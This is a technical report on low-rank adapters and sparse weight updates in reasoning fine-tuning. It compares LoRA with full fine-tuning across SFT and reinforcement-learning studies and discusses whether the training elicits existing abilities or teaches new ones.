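# Low-rank, sparse and transferable weight updates in reasoning fine-tuning

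## Weight updates, low-rank adapters and what elicitation means

Reasoning fine-tuning is further training that teaches a general-purpose language model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words, as the model checks its work, backtracks and tries again. The training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Since 2025 several research groups have found that very small changes are enough. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) started with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They left those weights unchanged and trained a small add-on with less than 0.03% as many numbers, using 1,000 solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1. The score on the 2024 American Invitational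 Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 23% to 50%. Retraining every weight instead raised it to 60%.

Many researchers conclude that fine-tuning only brought out a reasoning ability that was already in the model. This may well be right in many cases, but it depends on what counts as a "small" change to the weights and what it means for an ability to be "in" a model already. People use both phrases loosely.

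### Weights and the training that sets them

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers representing the text so far, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes on the result. In models such as Qwen or Meta's Llama, fine-tuning usually targets seven matrices per layer. Four are in the attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and three are in the feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately.

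Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), while an algorithm adjusts every weight to improve the predictions. The resulting pretrained-only model is good at continuing text. Developers usually train it further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model like the one Ward and colleagues started from. An ability that is "already there" in an instruction-tuned model may therefore come from its developer's fine-tuning after pretraining. Pretrained-only models also differ in what their developers trained them on. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines ran their first mathematics experiments on pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B. They avoided Qwen for these experiments because its developers had included pretraining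 data that improve mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what later training adds.

Two methods turn a starting model into a long-form reasoner. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on reasoning traces, which are complete solutions from another model, by raising the probability it gives to each token of the trace. Training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the problem and the y's are the tokens of the solution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, an automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version samples several attempts per problem and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, so that training reinforces only the attempts that score above average. A problem provides no training signal if every attempt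 at it fails.

### The low-rank adapter

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The most common way of allowing less is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft to save memory and storage. They freeze a weight matrix W and add to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are all that training can touch:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an n_out × n_in matrix, then B is n_out × r and A is r × n_in. The constant α sets the strength of the adapter, and dividing α by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same for any r. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training starts from the original model.

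The number r is the adapter's rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so an adapter of rank r can change W in at most r directions. When r = 1, for example, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the adapter computes the dot product a·x and adds that multiple of b to the output. However large W is, a rank-1 adapter can only shift the output along b, in proportion to how far the input points along a.

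A rank-r adapter trains r(n_in + n_out) parameters instead of the n_in × n_out weights in the full matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same width and rank as its example. Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, adapting all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B takes about three million trained parameters, by Thinking Machines' count.

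After training, one can multiply out BA and add it to W, so that the model runs as fast as it did before. The merged matrix has the same shape as the old one, but nearly all of its 16.8 million entries may be different, even though the update has low rank.

### Five senses of "small"

Researchers call an update small in at least five senses. (The weight update, ΔW for a single matrix, is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and before it.)

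- The number of trained parameters, meaning how many numbers the training was free to adjust.
- The rank of ΔW.
- Update sparsity, the share of stored weights that are the same before and after. The word "stored" matters, because most models keep their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format accurate to about three significant digits, and a slight nudge can vanish in the rounding.
- The norm of ΔW, or how far the weights moved in total: usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
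- Description length, the number of bits it takes to specify the update to someone who already has the starting model.

Two tiny matrices are enough to pull these apart.

```
D = | 0.01   0    |        E = | 0.01   0.01 |
    | 0      0.01 |            | 0.01   0.01 |
```

D leaves half its cells at zero, so it is the sparser of the two. But its rows point in different directions, which gives it rank 2, the most that a 2 by 2 matrix can have. E changes every cell and has rank 1, since its rows are identical. It is the product of the column (0.1, 0.1) and the row (0.1, 0.1), exactly the sort of thing a rank-1 adapter produces. No rank-1 adapter can produce D. At the width of a real model the contrast becomes extreme:

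| 4096 by 4096 update | 0.01 on the diagonal only | 0.01 in every cell |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Update sparsity | 99.98% | 0% |
| Rank | 4,096 (the maximum) | 1 |
| Norm | 0.64 | 40.96 |
| Description | one value and a short rule | one value and a short rule |

The table omits the number of trained parameters because it can't be determined from the finished matrix. Either update could come from training one parameter or all 16.8 million. Norm is also independent of the rest. Multiplying either matrix by a thousand makes its norm a thousand times larger but doesn't change its rank or sparsity. If a coin toss set each entry of the right-hand matrix to +0.01 or −0.01, its norm and sparsity would stay the same, but describing it would take about 16.8 million bits, one for each toss.

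Sparsity and low rank can also occur separately in real updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, defined broadly to include training on human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, yet in the four models whose rank the paper reports, the updates had on average over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Like the diagonal update, they were sparse but high in rank. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite case. Training just thirteen numbers produces most of the gain on a set of school word problems, and because fixed matrices spread those numbers into every adapted layer, the change can still reach almost any weight.

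Description length is the least intuitive of the five. Earlier researchers had compressed the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that this is still a long description. For SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, it comes to three billion bits, while the largest dataset they fine-tuned on takes about thirty million. Anyone with the starting model could rebuild the update from the data and training code, which together take about a hundredth as many bits. In the opening example, the full fine-tune and the rank-1 adapter of Ward and colleagues can both be rebuilt from the same thousand traces and a little code, so by this measure the two updates are about equally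 small.

### Elicitation, teaching and the case in between

Elicitation is fine-tuning that makes a model use an ability it already has, while teaching supplies an ability it lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in nearly these terms and points out that it is hard to apply because a model that needs elicitation and one that needs teaching can start with the same score. A model may fail an arithmetic test because it cannot add, or because it answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "a simple addition problem", which is true but scores zero. In the second case, one example of the desired kind of answer could be enough, because it only has to pick out one of a few things the model can already do. Picking one of sixteen equally likely candidates takes four bits.

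People with little data and computing power can elicit an ability that a model already has, but teaching it a new one takes more of both. *Bits That Count*, a study of the same question, argues that a model that has a dangerous ability but has never been given the right prompt poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability.

Whether a model "already has" an ability is a matter of degree. It might solve a problem once in five attempts, once in a hundred thousand, or never in any feasible number. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with two measurements on the starting model. One is whether complete correct solutions turn up within a feasible number of samples. The other is whether the model can carry out each component skill on its own, without having to combine them. When both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model already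 does, which is elicitation. When both are low, some of the necessary skills seem to be missing and the model needs teaching.

The remaining models have every component skill but never combine them into a complete solution, a case Qu calls "composition-limited". The standard illustration comes from Yuan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on separate functions f and g, withheld the combination f(g(x)), and found that the models could then learn it through reinforcement learning. However, in Qu's own tests on three small language models, some checkpoints carried out every component reliably but failed to improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, they began to improve.

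Whether such a model had the ability before training is debatable, but it did lack something specific. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), part of what it lacked was practice in choosing which skill to use next, since single-skill tasks never require that choice. Yet models can learn to combine skills with little training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started with models that had learned the separate skills and trained them on between 50 and 12,800 combined examples, using reinforcement learning, SFT or LoRA. It found the effort needed to be "remarkably low". We would therefore expect a small training effort both in this intermediate case and in plain elicitation, so we can't distinguish them by the amount of effort alone.

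### From a small update to a latent ability

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the term "parametric view" for the inference that if a weight update was small, the model already had the ability. It is one of several arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. Morris and colleagues offer a version of it as one theory of their own result. They suggest that the knowledge may already be stored in the model, so that only the style has to change, and that learning to write longer answers may take very few parameters. Critics of the hypothesis answer that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which one would not expect if fine-tuning only activated an ability that was already complete.

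Inferring elicitation from a small update requires the premise that an update of that size could not have carried the ability itself. How plausible this is depends on what "small" means. A short description limits how much information an update can contain, because n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ different updates. Low rank and high sparsity limit an update's form more directly than its content. A rank-1 adapter has the lowest rank possible, but on an eight-billion-weight model it still has three million adjustable numbers, which can hold a fair amount of information.

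The idea predates reasoning models. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only d numbers and used a fixed random projection to spread them over all of a model's weights. They looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They interpreted d as the description length of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. When they pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, d fell steadily as pretraining went on, as expected if pretraining already learns most of what the task requires. Hu and colleagues drew on this finding when they hypothesized that the update to each weight matrix would have low rank.

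Ninety per cent of a score is a looser standard than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes-or-no test, the bar stands at 76.5%, and coin-flipping already gets 50%. Work on reasoning therefore tends to report the recovered share, which counts only the improvement:

recovered share = (score with the restricted update − starting score) / (score with full fine-tuning − starting score)

On AIME, Ward and colleagues recovered (50.0 − 23.3) / (60.0 − 23.3), or 73%, of the gap. They recovered 86% on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME figure is fragile because the test has only thirty problems. The scores represent 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, and one more or fewer than 15 would change the share by nine points. Far smaller updates than theirs can also recover a large share. *Quantifying Elicitation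 of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half of the gap between a pretrained-only model and its fully fine-tuned version, and that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovers 95%.

If a restricted update recovers a high share of the gain from full fine-tuning, that is good evidence that full fine-tuning had far more freedom to change the weights than it needed. But this share compares only the two updates, not what either added to the starting model. If full fine-tuning taught the model something new, a restricted update that recovers the whole gain may well have taught it too.

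## Supervised training on reasoning traces through low-rank adapters

The simplest way to test whether fine-tuning needs to update every weight is to run it twice on the same data, once through a low-rank adapter and once with all weights trainable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for long chains of thought in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model on which Ward and colleagues later recovered 73% to 90% of the gain with a rank-1 adapter.

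The comparison in the table below used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The traces covered hard competition problems and programming tasks, and removing those whose answers failed an automatic check left 12,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in code. The adapter had rank 64. Its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times that of full fine-tuning, and the other settings were the same.

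| Score (%) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| 7,000 traces, full fine-tuning | 87.8 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| 7,000 traces, adapter | 86.6 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 17,000 traces, full fine-tuning | 87.8 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| 17,000 traces, adapter | 86.6 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
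| QwQ, the teacher | 90.4 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The adapter's largest leads over full fine-tuning are on the two smallest tests. Its 6.7-point lead on AIME 2024 is two problems out of thirty, and its 20-point lead on AMC 2023 is eight out of forty. Full fine-tuning also did worse on AMC 2023 with 17,000 traces than with 7,000. On the three larger tests, the adapter is behind in all six comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 points, which looks like a real but small gap. On OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench, the recovered share is between 81% and 99%.

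The choice of teacher may also make the difference between the two students look smaller. Both score close to QwQ on most of the tests, and a student that copies a teacher has little room to surpass it. R1 is a stronger teacher, and full fine-tuning on 17,000 of its traces took the same starting model to 56.7% on AIME. Li and colleagues report that an adapter did about as well on the R1 traces, but that adapter had rank 256.

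Earlier studies had found adapters weak on tasks that require a lot of new knowledge. Since the adapter did well here, Li and colleagues infer that long-form reasoning requires little new knowledge, and that the model mainly learns the structure of a long solution, such as when to check, when to go back, and how one step follows from another. They tested this by corrupting the traces.

### What the damaged traces test

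Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ, made several damaged versions of them and trained the starting model on each version. In some versions, they corrupted the content of individual steps. In others, they shuffled or deleted intact steps, or replaced them with steps from other solutions. In these structural tests, they left the final write-up after the reasoning unchanged.

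| Training traces | Average score on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

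(For the starting model the paper prints an average of 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.)

Differences of three or four points in this table mean little. Removing a fifth of the sentences with reasoning keywords lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing half of them lowered it by 0.4, which only noise can explain. So wrong answers and missing keywords did little or no measurable harm, but shuffling all the steps eliminated most of the gain.

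Models trained on traces with broken structure still learned the style of the traces. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as much as the starting model and used 45 times as many reasoning keywords, but its average score was 53.5%, no better than before. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of answers opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning only has to make answers longer.

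The test with all digits random is harder to reconcile with the claim that content hardly matters, because the average fell to 2.7%, far below the starting model. Training with 70% random digits may have done less damage because the correct digit was still the most likely one. If a random digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, then at 70% corruption the correct digit appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong one with probability 0.07. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would still rate the correct digit about five times as likely as any other. At 100% corruption every digit has probability 0.10, and a model that learns this writes random numbers. Real traces are messier, since the earlier digits that the model has to work from are wrong too, but the calculation shows why 70% corruption is a much weaker test than it sounds.

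The evidence supports a narrower version of the paper's interpretation. A few thousand traces full of wrong digits could hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so the arithmetic in its good answers presumably came from the starting model. The ordering of steps, however, may have come from the traces. Before training, the model's AIME answers averaged 825 tokens and contained almost no reasoning keywords. After training on correct traces, they averaged 15,902 tokens and 261 keywords, and the shuffling test suggests that the traces had to be in a coherent order to produce the gain. If the model already had the component skills and the traces taught it how to combine them, this resembles Qu's composition-limited case more than plain elicitation.

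The tests on damaged traces may not have used adapters. Li and colleagues ran them with "the same hyperparameters" as their main experiments, which included training both with and without adapters, and do not specify which method they used for these tests. The results are evidence about what a model learns from reasoning traces, but they don't establish what fits into a low-rank update.

### When an adapter runs out of room

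A year earlier, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had reached a much less favourable conclusion about adapters in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, on programming and mathematics. They tested ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method. One set of experiments used question-and-answer data, with about 73 million tokens of code and 103 million of mathematics. The other continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages.

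When trained on raw text, even rank 256 fell well short of full fine-tuning, scoring 22.4% against 26.3% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and 20.3% against 29.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The gap widened as the data grew. When trained on questions and answers, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code (49.8% against 49.7%) and came within a point on mathematics. Lower ranks were enough for mathematics but not for code, where rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer than code to what the model read in pretraining.

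They also measured the updates that full fine-tuning produced on raw code. Accounting for 90% of the variation in such an update required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have. This may not explain why adapters fell behind. As they point out, full fine-tuning doesn't favor low-rank solutions, so one may exist that it doesn't find. Adding faint random noise to a weight matrix also produces a similar spread of directions.

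In September 2025, Thinking Machines studied how the results of supervised training depend on data size. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, both in full and through adapters of rank 1 to 512, on the instruction-following dataset Tulu3 and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of 1.2 million reasoning traces. Each run made a single pass through its data, and they kept the best learning rate for each rank.

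They measured log loss, the quantity that SFT minimises, averaged over the tokens of the text, rather than scoring answers. Log loss gives smooth curves, whereas the score on a thirty-problem test jumps by about three percentage points with each additional correct answer.

At high ranks, the loss curves for adapters and full fine-tuning nearly coincided, with loss falling linearly in the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first, then improved more slowly, and the lowest ranks slowed soonest. Thinking Machines interpret this as an adapter running out of capacity. It keeps up as long as its trained parameters can hold the information in the data, at about two bits per parameter by one estimate. On this account, Biderman's and Li's results don't conflict, because Biderman trained on far more data (20 billion tokens) than Li (17,000 traces).

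A high-rank adapter can still have many parameters. At rank 256, an adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion, almost 9% as many as the model itself. A match at that rank is useful when memory is limited, but it is little evidence about very small updates. Log loss is also an imperfect measure because it averages over every token, and many tokens in a long solution are predictable. Two models could have nearly the same loss and still differ at the few tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds, so equal loss curves don't guarantee equal scores on AIME.

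An adapter can also do worse than full fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to its capacity, such as the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged over for each weight update. In training on 10,000 reasoning traces, the gap between the two methods grew with the batch size, and a higher rank did not close it. Thinking Machines think the likely cause is that an adapter's update is the product of two matrices, which is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so in practice the gap can often be avoided.

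An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it adapts. Many people had followed the original advice to adapt only the attention matrices. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion. Adapting only the feed-forward matrices worked about as well as adapting everything. Biderman and colleagues had found much the same on code. So if a small adapter fails, the cause may be its placement, which can't be judged from the number of trained parameters alone.

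### More traces, smaller models

Li's experiment used a fairly large model and a modest number of traces. By 2026 other groups had trained adapters on hundreds of thousands of traces, with less consistent results.

Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, work at Qualcomm and want a phone to switch between ordinary chat and long-form reasoning by turning an adapter on and off. They made five passes through all 1.2 million traces of OpenThoughts3 with two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With full fine-tuning, AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 61% for the larger model and from 9% to 51% for the smaller one. Their scores give the following recovered shares for adapters:

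| Recovered share | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | AMC 2023 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, rank 64 | 73% | 59% | 84% | 80% | 62% | 40% |
| 7B model, rank 128 | 90% | 57% | 89% | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| 3B model, rank 128 | 21% | 45% | 50% | 11% | 40% | 0% |

The GPQA column is unreliable because full fine-tuning gained only about ten points there and the scores have just two digits. Still, the 3B model's adapter recovered far less than the 7B model's, even though at the same rank it trained more parameters relative to model size (7.8% against 4.2%). Bondarenko and colleagues name the adapter's capacity and the details of its training as possible causes. The smaller model may also have had less ability to elicit and needed more teaching, though they don't draw that conclusion. Their dense and adapter runs also used different batch sizes and learning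 rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

They also ran a search over settings, using a single pass through 50,000 traces. Rank hardly mattered between 32 and 256, with the 7B model's average over five tests staying between 38.8% and 40.2%. This is weak evidence that rank 32 is enough, because every rank will look equally good when training gains nothing overall. The starting model already averages 40% on those tests, under slightly different sampling settings, and the 3B model did worse after this training than before it. These results are also a reason not to generalise from Li's 7,000 traces, which raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on OlympiadBench by about ten points.

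In *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), much of the gap between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning comes from the training settings rather than from low rank. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained-only mathematics model, was trained on 350,000 reasoning traces, full fine-tuning averaged 44.1% over five tests, while ordinary adapters averaged 35.1% at rank 64 and 38.2% at rank 256. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the adapters' averages to 39.6% and 40.9%. Raising α, the constant that sets an adapter's strength, had about the same effect at rank 64 but increased the average at rank 256 to 42.8%. This narrowed the gap at rank 256 from about 6 points to just over 1 without changing the number of trained parameters.

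The reason why α and the learning rate behave differently is visible in a single training step. If the step changes A by δA and B by δB, the weight update changes by

(α/r)(B·δA + δB·A + δB·δA)

The first two terms reduce the loss. The third is a by-product of changing both matrices at once, and there's no reason for it to reduce the loss. Since δA and δB both grow in proportion to the learning rate, doubling it doubles the first two terms but quadruples the third, whereas doubling α doubles all three. The paper recommends α = 256√r, which gives 4,096 at rank 256, compared with 256 or 512 from the usual rules of thumb.

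Even the best adapters stayed slightly behind on this task. The paper interprets this as evidence that the task requires substantial learning capacity. That fits the Thinking Machines account, but the effect of limited capacity is hard to separate from the effect of any remaining tuning problems.

Two further results concern models without any instruction tuning, so it is harder to argue that a developer's earlier fine-tuning had already prepared them for reasoning training. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts reached 60% on AIME 2024, and a rank-32 adapter trailed by 13%. The gap shrank to 6% after a second stage, in which the model wrote its own solutions and a teacher model graded every token. The lab had expected adapters to do worse with so much data and large batches, so limited adapter capacity and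 the batch-size penalty may both contribute to the gap.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Distillation*, a documentation page for its training service, reports that Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a newer pretrained-only model, scored about 65% on AIME 2024 after training with a rank-128 adapter for 3,000 steps of 128 traces each. The page gives no score for full fine-tuning, so the share of its performance that the adapter recovers is unknown. The result does show that a low-rank update alone can take a pretrained model to strong long-form reasoning, although Qwen's developers include a lot of mathematical material in pretraining.

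### Equal scores from different weight changes

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) examined the weights and found that even if an adapter matches full fine-tuning on every test, the two methods can change the model in different ways. The adapter's update is not simply the full update with the superfluous changes left out.

The analysis uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece acts like a rank-1 adapter that responds to direction v and shifts the output along u, with strength σ. Comparing the strongest pieces before and after fine-tuning shows whether training adjusted directions the matrix already used or brought in others.

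Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning almost always kept the original singular vectors of the weight matrices and adjusted them slightly, while adapters added strong new ones. They call these new vectors intruder dimensions, defined as those whose cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below some threshold. Intruder dimensions appeared in RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks, where both methods reached equivalent accuracy, and in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code and mathematics, at ranks up to 256. They had disappeared at rank 2,048 on mathematics.

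Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more of the language ability they had gained in pretraining, but the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to the score on the new task. To test whether these dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else unchanged. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

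Adapters still tend to forget less than full fine-tuning on a single task. Biderman and colleagues found this most clearly for code. After training on programming questions, a fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on tests of common sense and general reasoning, against 50.9% for one trained with a rank-64 adapter. The advantage reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

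The evidence is less clear for reasoning fine-tunes. Li and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics problems in several languages. The starting model scored 42.3%. Training on 17,000 R1 traces lowered this to 33.7% with full fine-tuning and 38.7% with an adapter. With 17,000 QwQ traces, the adapter did worse than full fine-tuning, scoring 30.6% compared with 33.0%.

The intruder dimensions also show why the shape of an update is a poor guide to whether training added an ability or brought out one the model already had. If an adapter and full fine-tuning on the same data produce models that solve the same problems, judging by shape can lead to contradictory conclusions. The adapter's new directions might suggest that training added the ability, while full fine-tuning's small adjustments to old directions might suggest that the model already had it.

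Low-rank updates may also be enough to teach a model a new skill. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to reason further and further ahead without writing out the steps. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 completed the same final stage as full fine-tuning, with slightly less computation but more training steps, though there was only one run of each. If the curriculum does teach the skill, as the title indicates, then eight directions per matrix were enough for the model to learn it.

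If an adapter succeeds, a low-rank update is sufficient to produce the new behaviour from that starting model. Failure is weaker evidence that such an update is insufficient, because a different α, batch size or choice of layers might have worked. Finding out where the ability came from requires testing the starting model itself, as Li and colleagues did. Before fine-tuning, they let several models attempt each OlympiadBench problem many times and used the known answers to pick the best attempt. Between 2 and 16 attempts were enough to match a single attempt by the same model after fine-tuning on long traces. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from the traces.

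## Reinforcement learning through very small adapters

Reinforcement learning works through much smaller adapters than supervised training does. In the most extreme experiments, training adjusts a single number.

### A reasoning model for nine dollars

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) tested how cheaply reinforcement learning could improve a small model's reasoning. They trained adapters, usually of rank 32, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's solutions to write long chains of thought. Training ran on two GPUs that each rent for about a dollar an hour. The problems came from datasets that other groups had used to fully fine-tune the same model. The table compares the best adapter with the full fine-tune trained on the same 7,000 problems.

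| Score (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3 | 16.7 | 62.5 | 82.6 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.7 | 13.3 | 62.5 | 85.4 | 34.9 | 26.8 | 41.6 |
| Adapter | 43.3 | 26.7 | 77.5 | 87.0 | 36.4 | 32.7 | 50.6 |

(Minerva is a set of 272 undergraduate-level problems in mathematics and science.)

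With the adapter, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 7 for the starting model. Reproducing this result costs about $9 at that rental price, $8 for training and $1 for testing. Reproducing every experiment in the paper would cost $526.

This comparison makes the adapter look too good. Full fine-tuning on these problems raised the average by only 0.4 points, so the adapter's recovered share would be over 2,000%, which is meaningless. DeepScaleR, the strongest of the fully fine-tuned models, is a better comparison. An adapter trained on the same 40,000 problems averaged 48.4% against DeepScaleR's 48.7%, a recovered share of 95%. That figure is probably somewhat high, because Wang and colleagues tested many checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the best test scores. Training and testing all the checkpoints for the $9 model costs $31.

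The starting score is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues took one answer to each of the thirty AIME problems, which is clearly too few to establish a baseline. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, took 32 answers per problem from the same untrained model and got an average of 32.4% on AIME 2024. With that baseline, the adapter's gain would be 11 points instead of 20. But the two groups' settings differ in other ways (the same model scored ten points lower on MATH500 in Yin's evaluation), so Yin's baseline can't simply replace Wang's.

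Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapter quickly learns the format that earns reward, without changing the model's knowledge. In most of their runs, the best checkpoint came when the reward for correct formatting peaked or became unstable, or shortly before. This timing fits their hypothesis but doesn't rule out that the model also learned to reason better. Longer answers probably don't explain the best checkpoint's performance, since answers were often shortest around the same point. The model may have learned to finish within its length limit, which would be elicitation.

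Rank made little difference. With a set of 1,390 problems, adapters of rank 4 to 64 all averaged between 47% and 49%. But all these adapters started from a model that already did long-form reasoning, so Tina is evidence only about improving such a model.

### Rank 1 on pretrained-only models

Thinking Machines removed this head start by running reinforcement learning on pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B, which they chose over Qwen because of Qwen's mathematical pretraining data. They trained on the GSM8K word problems and the harder MATH competition problems. For each rank, and for full fine-tuning, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the best results. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. They had expected this because they estimated that the rewards in the MATH run carried at most 320,000 bits of information,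 about a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter.

Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, another pretrained-only model, on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each, full fine-tuning and adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same rate, both in training and on AIME 2024 and 2025. With both methods, the chains of thought grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check their work. So a low-rank update can produce typical long-form reasoning behaviour in a model without instruction tuning. However, answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, which lowered all the scores, and differences between the methods might appear with longer answers.

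By contrast, Yin and colleagues concluded that rank 1 is too restrictive for reinforcement learning. They compared more than a dozen adapter methods on Tina's starting model, training on about 17,000 problems. The averages they print don't match the six test scores beside them, so this report's table also gives the plain average of those scores.

| Update | Printed average (%) | Average of the six scores (%) |
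|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |

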